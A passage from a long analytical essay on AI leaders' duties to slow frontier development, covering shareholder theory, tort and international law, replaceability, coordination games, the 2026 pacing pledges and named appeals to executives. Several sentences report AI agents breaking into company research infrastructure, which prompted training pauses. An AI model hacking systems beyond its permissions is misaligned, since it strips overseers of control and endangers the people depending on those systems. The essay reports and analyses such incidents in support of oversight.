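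On the other reading, Anthropic was a supplier that turned down a contract. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Governments may lawfully do many things that no citizen has to help with. The death penalty is legal in much of the United States, yet in 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of seven products to keep them out of lethal injections. States that wanted to execute people had to find other drugs or methods, but few would say that Pfizer had usurped the authority of their legislatures.

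The second reading fits Anthropic's refusal better. The company declined the terms openly and offered to help with the changeover, and the government could still buy from others or ask Congress for a law compelling suppliers. The government had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, though lawyers could dispute whether the act lets a president remove a supplier's terms. The department was right to reject the proposed telephone calls, which are much harder to defend because they would have given executives a say in particular operations. The charge of defiance would be stronger if every frontier company had refused the same terms together, leaving the government with no capable supplier.

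### What Friedman allowed

Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars, so it matters whether Amodei was entitled to risk that money. Friedman's own article suggests he may have been. Friedman accepted that owners can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its investors knew this when they bought in, so a leader who gives up revenue for the company's stated purpose is not taxing them in Friedman's sense.

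But developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit is such a broad purpose that it could justify either pausing development or speeding it up, so the charter permits sacrifices without clearly requiring any. Alphabet and Meta have no such charter. Friedman also allowed a sole owner to follow his conscience, because he would be spending his own money. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes but owns only around 13% of the company, so he would mostly be spending other shareholders' money.

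Friedman's best-known limit is that executives must pursue profit within the basic rules of society, including those "embodied in ethical custom". He did not say what ethical custom covers, and at the end of the article he mentions only open competition without deception or fraud. The custom against endangering strangers' lives for money is among the firmest. An executive who believes Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction could hardly claim that custom permits the risk. Friedman might answer that pollution also kills strangers, and that he left the limits on pollution to legislators. But a company that lobbies against a safety law can't defend itself by saying that it only follows the rules, because it helped decide what they are.

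In "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales found a different gap in Friedman's view that a company should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes if they wished. That works only if money can undo the harm. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do better if Walmart stops selling high-capacity magazines than if they receive the profits and donate them to gun control. No dividend would let Alphabet's shareholders reverse a catastrophe caused by AI, and they would be among its victims. A leader who held back to avoid such a catastrophe might be serving the owners faithfully.

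### The duty of care

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them, already obliges companies to take reasonable care not to injure outsiders. Since Friedman told executives to obey the law, this duty is part of their mandate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to frontier AI. The paper cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs did without one, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. An AI company therefore can't defend a skipped safety test merely by showing that its rivals skip it too.

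Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later turned the reasoning into a formula. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million, so a company would be negligent if it skipped a $20 million test that would have prevented the attack.

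Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm done by third parties. They think AI companies should likewise answer for misuse of their models, though courts may not accept this argument by analogy. They also argue that voluntary safety standards can acquire legal force, because a court may treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

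Tort law works poorly for the largest harms. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. The United States caps the nuclear industry's liability at roughly what it can insure, but Kierans and colleagues note that this does nothing to reduce the risk.

### People with no vote

Foreigners have even less protection. In 1984 gas from a plant run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal. The victims sued in New York, but a federal judge sent the case to India, where the government settled for $470 million. American courts might also decline to hear cases brought by people harmed abroad by an American AI model.

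A defender of the mandate view can say that every government looks after its own citizens, so Nigerians should look to their own government. The philosopher Robert Goodin noted in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988) that states may do things to their citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as tax them, conscript them or take their land for a road. He concluded that duties to compatriots are a way of dividing up duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. A doctor may put her own patients first, but she may not endanger another doctor's patients. On this account, an American president may favour Americans when sharing out the benefits of AI, but has no mandate to impose a serious risk on everyone else.

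Neither side in the Pentagon dispute did much for foreigners. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed some intelligence collection abroad. The companies' proposals for regulation have a similar bias. Axios reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman's version would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. That might protect people abroad from a reckless developer, but it would not give them a vote.

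International law does limit the harm a state may allow to cross its borders. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which had damaged farmland in Washington State. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury. The farmers had ruined crops as evidence, whereas the case against frontier AI still rests largely on forecasts.

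### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to get around that problem. They argue that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law and covers threats to human survival. Under this principle, when harm might be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without a new treaty. If they are right, an official who ignores the risk to win a race is breaking the state's obligations and can't use a national mandate as an excuse.

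The argument depends on contested law. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. The main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is a weak basis for binding the two leading AI powers. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies to people outside American territory, who make up most of those at risk.

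Precaution can also support opposite policies. Druzin and colleagues say experts generally agree that the risk of extinction is not zero, but the same is true of many other dangers. US officials could reply that letting China pull ahead is also a potentially irreversible harm, and that precaution requires them to build faster. Choosing between these dangers requires an estimate of how likely each one is, but the precautionary principle was meant to let states act before anyone could make that estimate. The principle also does not specify how strict regulation must be, so a government might claim to comply by passing a weak law.

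No court could readily force the United States or China to comply, because neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small island state, the UN General Assembly asked that court what states must do to protect the climate. In July 2025 the judges answered that states have binding duties to prevent significant harm. The Assembly could ask a similar question about AI, although an advisory opinion would not itself bind either country.

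## Whether one leader's refusal would change anything

No court can make Washington or Beijing slow down, so restraint depends for now on power holders choosing it, and many of them say that choosing it alone would be pointless. Jared Kaplan gave this reason when he defended dropping Anthropic's promise to pause, and Scott Bessent argued much the same for the whole United States. This is the argument from replaceability, which holds that refusing to act makes no difference because someone else will do the same thing. Views on what leaders owe divide mainly over this argument. Those who think leaders must stop say that replaceability would not excuse a man playing Russian roulette. But the case for building carefully is much weaker if a refusal would keep the technology from being built.

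### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams told the best-known story about replaceability in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and he has small children to support. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would push the work along faster.

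Someone who judges acts only by their results will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams objected that this ignores who would do the work. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing. He also thought it attacks George's integrity to expect him to give up his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that efficient.

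Amodei resembles a George who took the job to keep it from someone worse. Williams's argument doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because Williams did not think integrity should always come first. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. If a careful company's refusal made extinction more likely, its leader would be closer to Jim than to George. But an AI leader has to guess what rivals would do, with less evidence than Jim has about the captain.

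In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the English philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each of them takes one bean from every villager instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small. By the same reasoning, a company that shortens the time available for safety work by two weeks cannot dismiss the effect as negligible just because four rivals do the same.

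The bean case differs somewhat from George's because every bandit adds to the total. If another bandit would have taken the same bean anyway, abstaining saves no beans. Glover accepted this, but he thought people use this excuse too quickly and overlook side effects such as the example a refusal sets.

### How complete the replacement would be

If a chief executive resigns, the board can easily appoint someone else, and training continues. Halting the company's training has a larger effect, although rivals could hire the staff and rent the computers. The effect also depends on the company's position. If the leading company is three months ahead and halts training, the frontier stops advancing for at most three months and then advances at the second company's pace. If the fourth-place company halts training, the frontier keeps advancing without a pause, though the companies ahead may feel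 a little less pressure.

Replacement can also happen inside a single company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested it might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Over the following week, the allocation of computing chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, since it held back the model that worried OpenAI most, but OpenAI as a whole barely reduced its computing.

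Even a short delay could matter if researchers used it well. If a year's delay to AI would lead to 30 million deaths, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay across the whole industry would lead to about 3.5 million, and would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to be justified. A delay by one company would lead to far fewer deaths, because its rivals would go on producing most of the same benefits. Replaceability therefore weakens the case against refusing as well as the case for it. The more certain it is that others will build the technology, the fewer people would miss out on cures because of a refusal, and the more the objection to refusing has to rest on who those others are.

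Amodei's position contains a related tension. He argues in his November essay that by working responsibly Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than "if we didn't exist". If so, Anthropic is not replaceable. He also thinks that rivals copy its good practices once recruits and customers reward them. Rivals might then copy its restraint too, at least if staff and customers rewarded it. He could answer that a rival gives up much less by copying a testing method than by copying a delay.

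### One careful company among five

The replaceability argument assumes that somebody else will go ahead, and only one person has to. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, whoever is most optimistic about the act effectively decides for everyone.

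Suppose that training a certain model would be a mistake, and that each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If one of the five has firmly ruled out training the model, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. That refusal lowers the risk by about seven percentage points, which is a lot if the mistake could be fatal. The risk would fall further, to 23%, if all five companies instead halved their error rate.

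These figures overstate how much one refusal would reduce the chance of a mistake, because the companies do not judge independently. They read the same research and hire from one another. If they were always wrong at the same time, the chance of a mistake would be 10% whether or not one of them refused.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to some extent to the group. A chief executive who wants to train a model that every rival considers too dangerous should treat their reluctance as evidence of having misjudged the danger. The advice applies less strongly to holding back alone, because a company that wrongly holds back leaves its rivals free to continue, whereas one that wrongly goes ahead may endanger everyone. This reason would not apply to a company that could stop the whole field by itself. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most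 advanced chips, perhaps comes closest to having that power.

### When pacing pays

Leaders also respond to what they expect from one another, which a simple game can model. Suppose a leader values the possible outcomes as follows, counting everything the leader cares about, including safety and money.

| | All rivals pace | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This company paces | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 | 2 |

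Let p be the chance that all the rivals pace. On average, pacing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3. With three rivals who decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to pace, because 0.87 cubed is roughly 2/3. A leader could therefore prefer that everyone pace, think each rival more likely than not to do so, and still race.

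Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player lacks assurance about what the others will do. Rivals are easier to trust when their choices move together. If a single law or frightening incident would lead either all three rivals to pace or none of them, each needs to be only two-thirds likely to pace.

If racing while the others pace is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing becomes 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Racing is then the better choice even for a leader who is certain that everyone else will pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although they would all be better off if everyone paced.

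The payoff of 0 for pacing alone is also open to question, since a six-week delay sets a company back much less than a two-year one. If pacing alone were worth 1, the original game would require a p of only 1/2, or about 79% for each of three rivals. A leader may also change the odds by moving first. If someone thinks the rivals have a 20% chance of pacing if the company races and a 55% chance if it visibly paces, pacing and racing have the same expected payoff in the original game, even though 55% is well below 2/3.

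The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Irving's view that the danger already makes it irrational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on capabilities, and that one laboratory stopping would make it easier for others to stop. In terms of the table, Irving thinks joining a race is worth less than staying out. If the 2 fell below 0, pacing would be the better choice whatever the rivals did. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was a lot less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

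### Which game the leaders describe

Most of the companies' leaders describe an assurance game. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that companies could coordinate their pace without sacrificing commercial advantage, and his main rivals endorsed a slower pace. These statements suggest that the leaders would rather slow down together than win a race.

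Bessent's remarks suggest a situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma between countries. Someone who thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead may well want to keep racing even if China slowed down, to make sure of winning. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says the companies feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma, mainly with one another and less with China.

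More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement warns that AI systems able to do AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reprinted in full in Clark, *Import AI 467*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who also signed, calls this a giant collective action problem.

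The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted only the option to pause later, with a third party's support. Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown in which AI development would still be much faster than it was that summer.

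What those tools would need to do depends on the game. In an assurance game, companies may hold back if they can see that their rivals are doing the same, so inspectors and shared measurements could solve most of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it could see its rivals holding back. Only a penalty large enough to make racing unattractive would stop it, and companies acting voluntarily would struggle to impose one.

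The leaders' words are weak evidence of which game they are in. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk can be unconvincing even in an assurance game. In the table, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rivals pace and 2 if they race, so it has a reason to promise to pace even though it won't. A careful rival will therefore discount the promise. Actions that would set back a company planning to race are more convincing.

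### What became of the September pledges

The two companies that made the most detailed pledges in September had already paused some training on their own. OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its newest model for about two weeks after discovering in July that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Competition therefore did not prevent short pauses after incidents. It was less clear whether a company would slow down for longer and without an incident to force it.

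Anthropic acted fairly quickly on its promise to admit outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. METR's team had six people, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which partly answers Karpf's worry about who would fund them, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

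A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic, but METR did publish something awkward for the company two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Its data covered mid-August to late October, too short a period to show much of any slowdown that began in September.

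Coordination moved more slowly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body to test models before deployment, but Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, notes that these talks had begun before the September pledges, in response to Hassabis's July essay. Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The US government took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements could help companies and countries trust one another, but none limits how fast anyone develops AI.

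On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safety and security. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

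In February Kaplan said that stopping alone would help nobody, but nine months later Anthropic was slowing down alone. These positions are compatible if a six-week delay does little harm and a long pause does a great deal. But the company can no longer say that competition rules out every unilateral delay.

Rivals responded mostly with proposals. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. By 8 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed about which unit to use and when to slow down, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). Without a shared unit, a company can hardly tell whether a rival is slowing down.

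Companies kept releasing new models. Google released Neon and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI had made a version of Astra public by early December. These releases count only modestly against the pledges, because the companies had probably done much of the work on them before September. Models released in 2027 will be a better test.

### Asilomar and the missile inspectors

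Supporters of moving first often cite history. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from referees to published accounts, and found that almost every one began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But a list of surviving mechanisms leaves out the first steps that nobody followed, so it cannot show how often going first works.

The 1974 moratorium on gene-splicing is probably the most encouraging case, because it grew partly out of one person's restraint. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg led the committee that called for the moratorium, and by most accounts academic laboratories complied until the Asilomar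 conference in February 1975.

The biologists had several advantages over AI companies. They gave up a few experiments for months, and most of them depended on public funders who could later enforce the rules. Hardly any had a commercial stake, since Genentech, the first big company built on gene-splicing, was founded only in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many scientists work for companies. The moratorium also bound only those who chose to join. In the same period, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used the new genetics to develop biological weapons.

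Rivals who do not trust each other need inspection, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987. The two countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and some lived for years outside a missile factory to check what left it.

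Mikhail Gorbachev had also tried going first. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. His restraint may still have helped convince Western leaders that he was serious.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei compares slowing AI development to treaties that capped the number of missiles. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up little strategic advantage. But missiles are large enough for inspectors to count or watch being destroyed, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, and perhaps check what they are running, but would find it much harder to detect that a company had discovered a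 more efficient way to train. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had only two sides, and it still ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

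## The case for appealing to leaders by name

No treaty or inspector can yet make an AI company slow down, so outsiders who want restraint mostly have to ask for it. Moral exhortation is publicly urging someone to do what you take to be their duty, and a named appeal directs it at an identified person, company or government. Supporters of named appeals think general statements about what "developers" should do are seriously flawed because nobody has to answer them.

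### What it means to address someone

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that when we hold people responsible, we treat them as participants in ordinary human relations. He thought that feeling resentment, gratitude or indignation towards someone is part of treating them this way. If a stranger treads on your hand while trying to help you, it hurts, but you don't resent it as you would if he did it out of contempt, because resentment is a response to the other person's attitude. Strawson contrasted this with the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a person to manage, cure or train. We take that attitude towards small children, and sometimes towards normal adults when dealing with them becomes a strain.

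A lot of discussion of AI companies takes the objective attitude. An analyst might predict that Altman will do whatever keeps investors happy, and design a tax accordingly. The prediction may be right, and the tax may be a good idea. But someone who saw Altman only as a mechanism to be predicted and managed would have no reason to write to him and ask him to justify his decisions.

Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, developed Strawson's idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that the world would be better with less pain in it, which gives anyone who can help a reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off your foot because you have a claim not to be stepped on. In making that demand, you assume that you have the authority to do so, and that he can recognise your authority, act on it, and answer to you if he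 doesn't.

Darwall thought that every moral obligation involves a demand that people have the authority to make of one another. People who state what developers owe the public are therefore making a demand, but they aren't asking anyone in particular to reply. Amodei can ignore such a statement without standing out from the other chief executives, but if he ignores a letter addressed to him by name, people can fairly ask him why.

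Darwall also adopted Strawson's point that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible. We blame a careless driver because of what the driver did, whether or not blame improves anyone's driving. If that is right, a named appeal could be justified even when it is unlikely to work, though most people who make one clearly hope it will.

### Why a few names might matter

In an afternoon, a campaigner could write to the dozen or so people with the most influence over frontier AI, whereas nobody could write to every driver in a country about road safety.

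People also tend to neglect duties they share with many others. In a 1968 experiment, psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used a recording to make students think that someone they were talking to over an intercom was having a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Naming someone may counteract this. Patrick Markey found in 2000 that people in crowded online chat rooms were slower to help a stranger, but the delay almost disappeared when the stranger asked one of them by name. However, the stranger only asked how to look at someone's profile, which is a much smaller favour than giving up billions of dollars.

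The 2023 Statement on AI Risk does not specify who should do what, so Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could all sign it without taking on any task.

A named person can also make a promise that others can hold them to. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, critics could quote the old policy, and Jared Kaplan had to explain the change. His explanation did not satisfy them, but it gave them a reason they could dispute. A refusal with reasons is therefore useful to the people who asked, because it shows them which of the leader's beliefs they would have to change.

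### A prophet and a bishop

Religious writers have described appeals like this for well over two thousand years. In the second book of Samuel, King David sleeps with Bathsheba, the wife of the soldier Uriah, then arranges for Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man with many sheep who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David is furious and says the man deserves to die. Nathan replies, "Thou art the man," and David confesses.

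David already had the right principle and applied it at once when he thought Nathan's story was about somebody else, so a sermon on rich men and lambs would not have changed him.

In 390, soldiers of the Roman emperor Theodosius massacred thousands of people in Thessalonica after a crowd there killed a commander. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, wrote to Theodosius that he could not celebrate the Eucharist in the emperor's presence until the emperor did penance, and reminded him that King David had repented. Ambrose added that he was writing in his own hand so that only Theodosius would read the letter. Theodosius did penance in public. In a later, more famous version, Ambrose bars the emperor's way at the church door, but historians mostly trust the letter over this account.

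Ambrose had also won an earlier confrontation with Theodosius, which should trouble anyone who admires his method. In 388 a Christian mob burned down a synagogue at Callinicum, on the Euphrates, and Theodosius ordered the local bishop to pay for rebuilding it. Ambrose wrote to object. When the letter failed, he challenged the emperor in church and would not continue the service until Theodosius dropped the matter. Ambrose used much the same method here to protect people who had attacked a minority, which shows that a brave, direct and successful appeal can still ask for the wrong thing.

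### The conditions for rebuke

The traditions that make rebuke a duty also limit it. Leviticus 19:17 commands people to rebuke a neighbour and forbids hating him. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and jurist, concluded that one should speak to the wrongdoer privately and gently, and explain that the rebuke is for his own good. He allowed public shaming, which the prophets had practised in Israel, only for people who persisted in offences against God after a private rebuke. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus tells his followers to raise a wrong with the offender alone, then with one or two others present, and only then before the whole congregation.

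Thomas Aquinas kept this order in the *Summa Theologiae*, written around 1270, but he made two exceptions that fit AI rather well. People may rebuke a public sin publicly. And someone who discovers a secret plan to betray a city to its enemies should expose it at once, unless a private warning is sure to stop it. Companies announce their frontier models publicly, and any danger would fall on third parties, so by Aquinas's reasoning a critic need not begin in private. Beginning in private may still be sensible, because a leader who first hears of a request from a journalist is likely to take it as an attack.

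Aquinas also asked whether a subordinate may correct a superior (II-II, question 33, article 4). He answered yes, because correction is an act of charity and we owe charity to everyone, but the subordinate must be gentle and respectful. Only those in authority may punish. If the faith itself is in danger, a subordinate should rebuke a superior even in public, as Paul did with Peter. The Qur'an has God tell Moses and Aaron to speak gently even to Pharaoh, in case he takes heed.

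Confucian writers held that a minister's job included remonstrance, which meant telling a ruler that he was wrong. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises a disciple not to deceive his ruler but to stand up to him. Another disciple, Zixia, adds that a gentleman earns the ruler's trust before criticizing him, because otherwise the ruler will take the criticism as slander. Protesters seldom have a leader's trust, so respected colleagues may be better placed to make some appeals.

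The traditions agree less on whether to speak when nobody will listen. Aquinas advised holding back if a rebuke would probably make the sinner worse. One passage of the Talmud says people should say what others will heed and not say what they won't. But in another, Rabbi Zeira urges Rabbi Simon to rebuke the household of the exilarch, the leader of the Jews in Babylonia. Simon answers that they won't accept it from him, and Zeira tells him to do it anyway. Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, thought that an ordinary minister should leave if his ruler kept ignoring him.

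According to a well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad, the best jihad, or struggle, is to speak a true word before an unjust ruler. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, thought that subjects could inform and counsel a ruler, but should use harsh words only if they alone would suffer for it, because an angry ruler might also punish others. Jacob Coxon met that condition when he resigned from Anthropic, because the equity he gave up was his own.

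Nathan, Ambrose and the Confucian ministers held recognised positions and shared the beliefs of the rulers they addressed. AI's critics lack these advantages. David thought that Nathan spoke for God, but a chief executive is unlikely to think that of a protester. The nearest substitute is the leader's own words. Several AI leaders have said that their work could kill everyone, and a critic can ask them to act on that statement without first persuading them of anything.

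### King in Birmingham

Martin Luther King Jr.'s "Letter from Birmingham Jail" is the usual modern model for appealing to leaders by name. King wrote it in April 1963, after the police arrested him for marching against segregation in defiance of a court order. Eight white Alabama clergymen had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". King answered them directly and courteously, and thanked one, Earl Stallings, for welcoming Black worshippers to his church.

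King also named officials, including Albert Boutwell, who had just beaten Eugene "Bull" Connor, the head of Birmingham's police, in the election for mayor. King wrote that Boutwell was much the gentler man but that both were segregationists. He hoped Boutwell would be reasonable enough to see that resisting desegregation was futile, but did not expect this without pressure. King thus kept to the old condition that a rebuke should leave the person room to improve, while telling Boutwell that being gentler than Connor was not enough. The same reply might apply to a company that defends itself by pointing to less careful rivals.

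King described four stages of a nonviolent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, preparing oneself, and taking direct action. He could show that his side had gone through them. The police had left many bombings of Black homes and churches unsolved. In September 1962 the city's merchants had promised to take down humiliating racial signs, but only a few came down, and those soon went back up. The campaigners had then postponed their protests until after the mayoral election. King argued that the point of direct action was to create enough tension that people who had refused to negotiate would have to.

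King's demands were easier to meet and to check than most demands about AI. A merchant could take down a sign in a minute, and anyone walking past could see whether it was still down.

### Fasting at the door

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to* (2025) reports that he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Two weeks later, the company had not publicly responded.

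The third demand fits Darwall's philosophy closely. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes Reichstadter as saying that if Amodei wouldn't stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". Reichstadter was asking Amodei to recognise him as someone entitled to an answer. Amodei could have answered him in half an hour without changing Anthropic's plans.

Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, began a similar fast outside Google DeepMind in London on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet joined him two days later. Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, reports that Trazzi looked for a request that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. According to Trazzi, a close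 colleague passed the letter on to Hassabis. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, but Sheremet continued.

Fasting at a powerful person's door is an old way to demand an answer. In early medieval Ireland, someone with a claim against a lord could fast outside his house, and the lord had to offer a pledge to settle the matter or lose his legal standing. A claimant who kept fasting after a proper offer lost the claim. Gandhi set out a stricter rule in 1924, writing that people should fast only against someone who loves them, and to reform that person rather than extort rights.

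Reichstadter would fail Gandhi's test, since Amodei was a stranger to him. He comes closer to meeting the Irish rule, because he said he would stop once Amodei agreed to meet him. A fast still exerts a kind of pressure that an argument doesn't. Some people who shared the strikers' fears objected online that a hunger strike makes its target look like a villain if he refuses, however good his reasons. Others replied that any protest implies wrongdoing, and that people accused of risking human extinction could hardly expect to look good.

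### The answers that came later

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. He replied, "I think so." He added that he had always dreamed of scientists working together as artificial general intelligence drew near, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the journalist Robert Wright.

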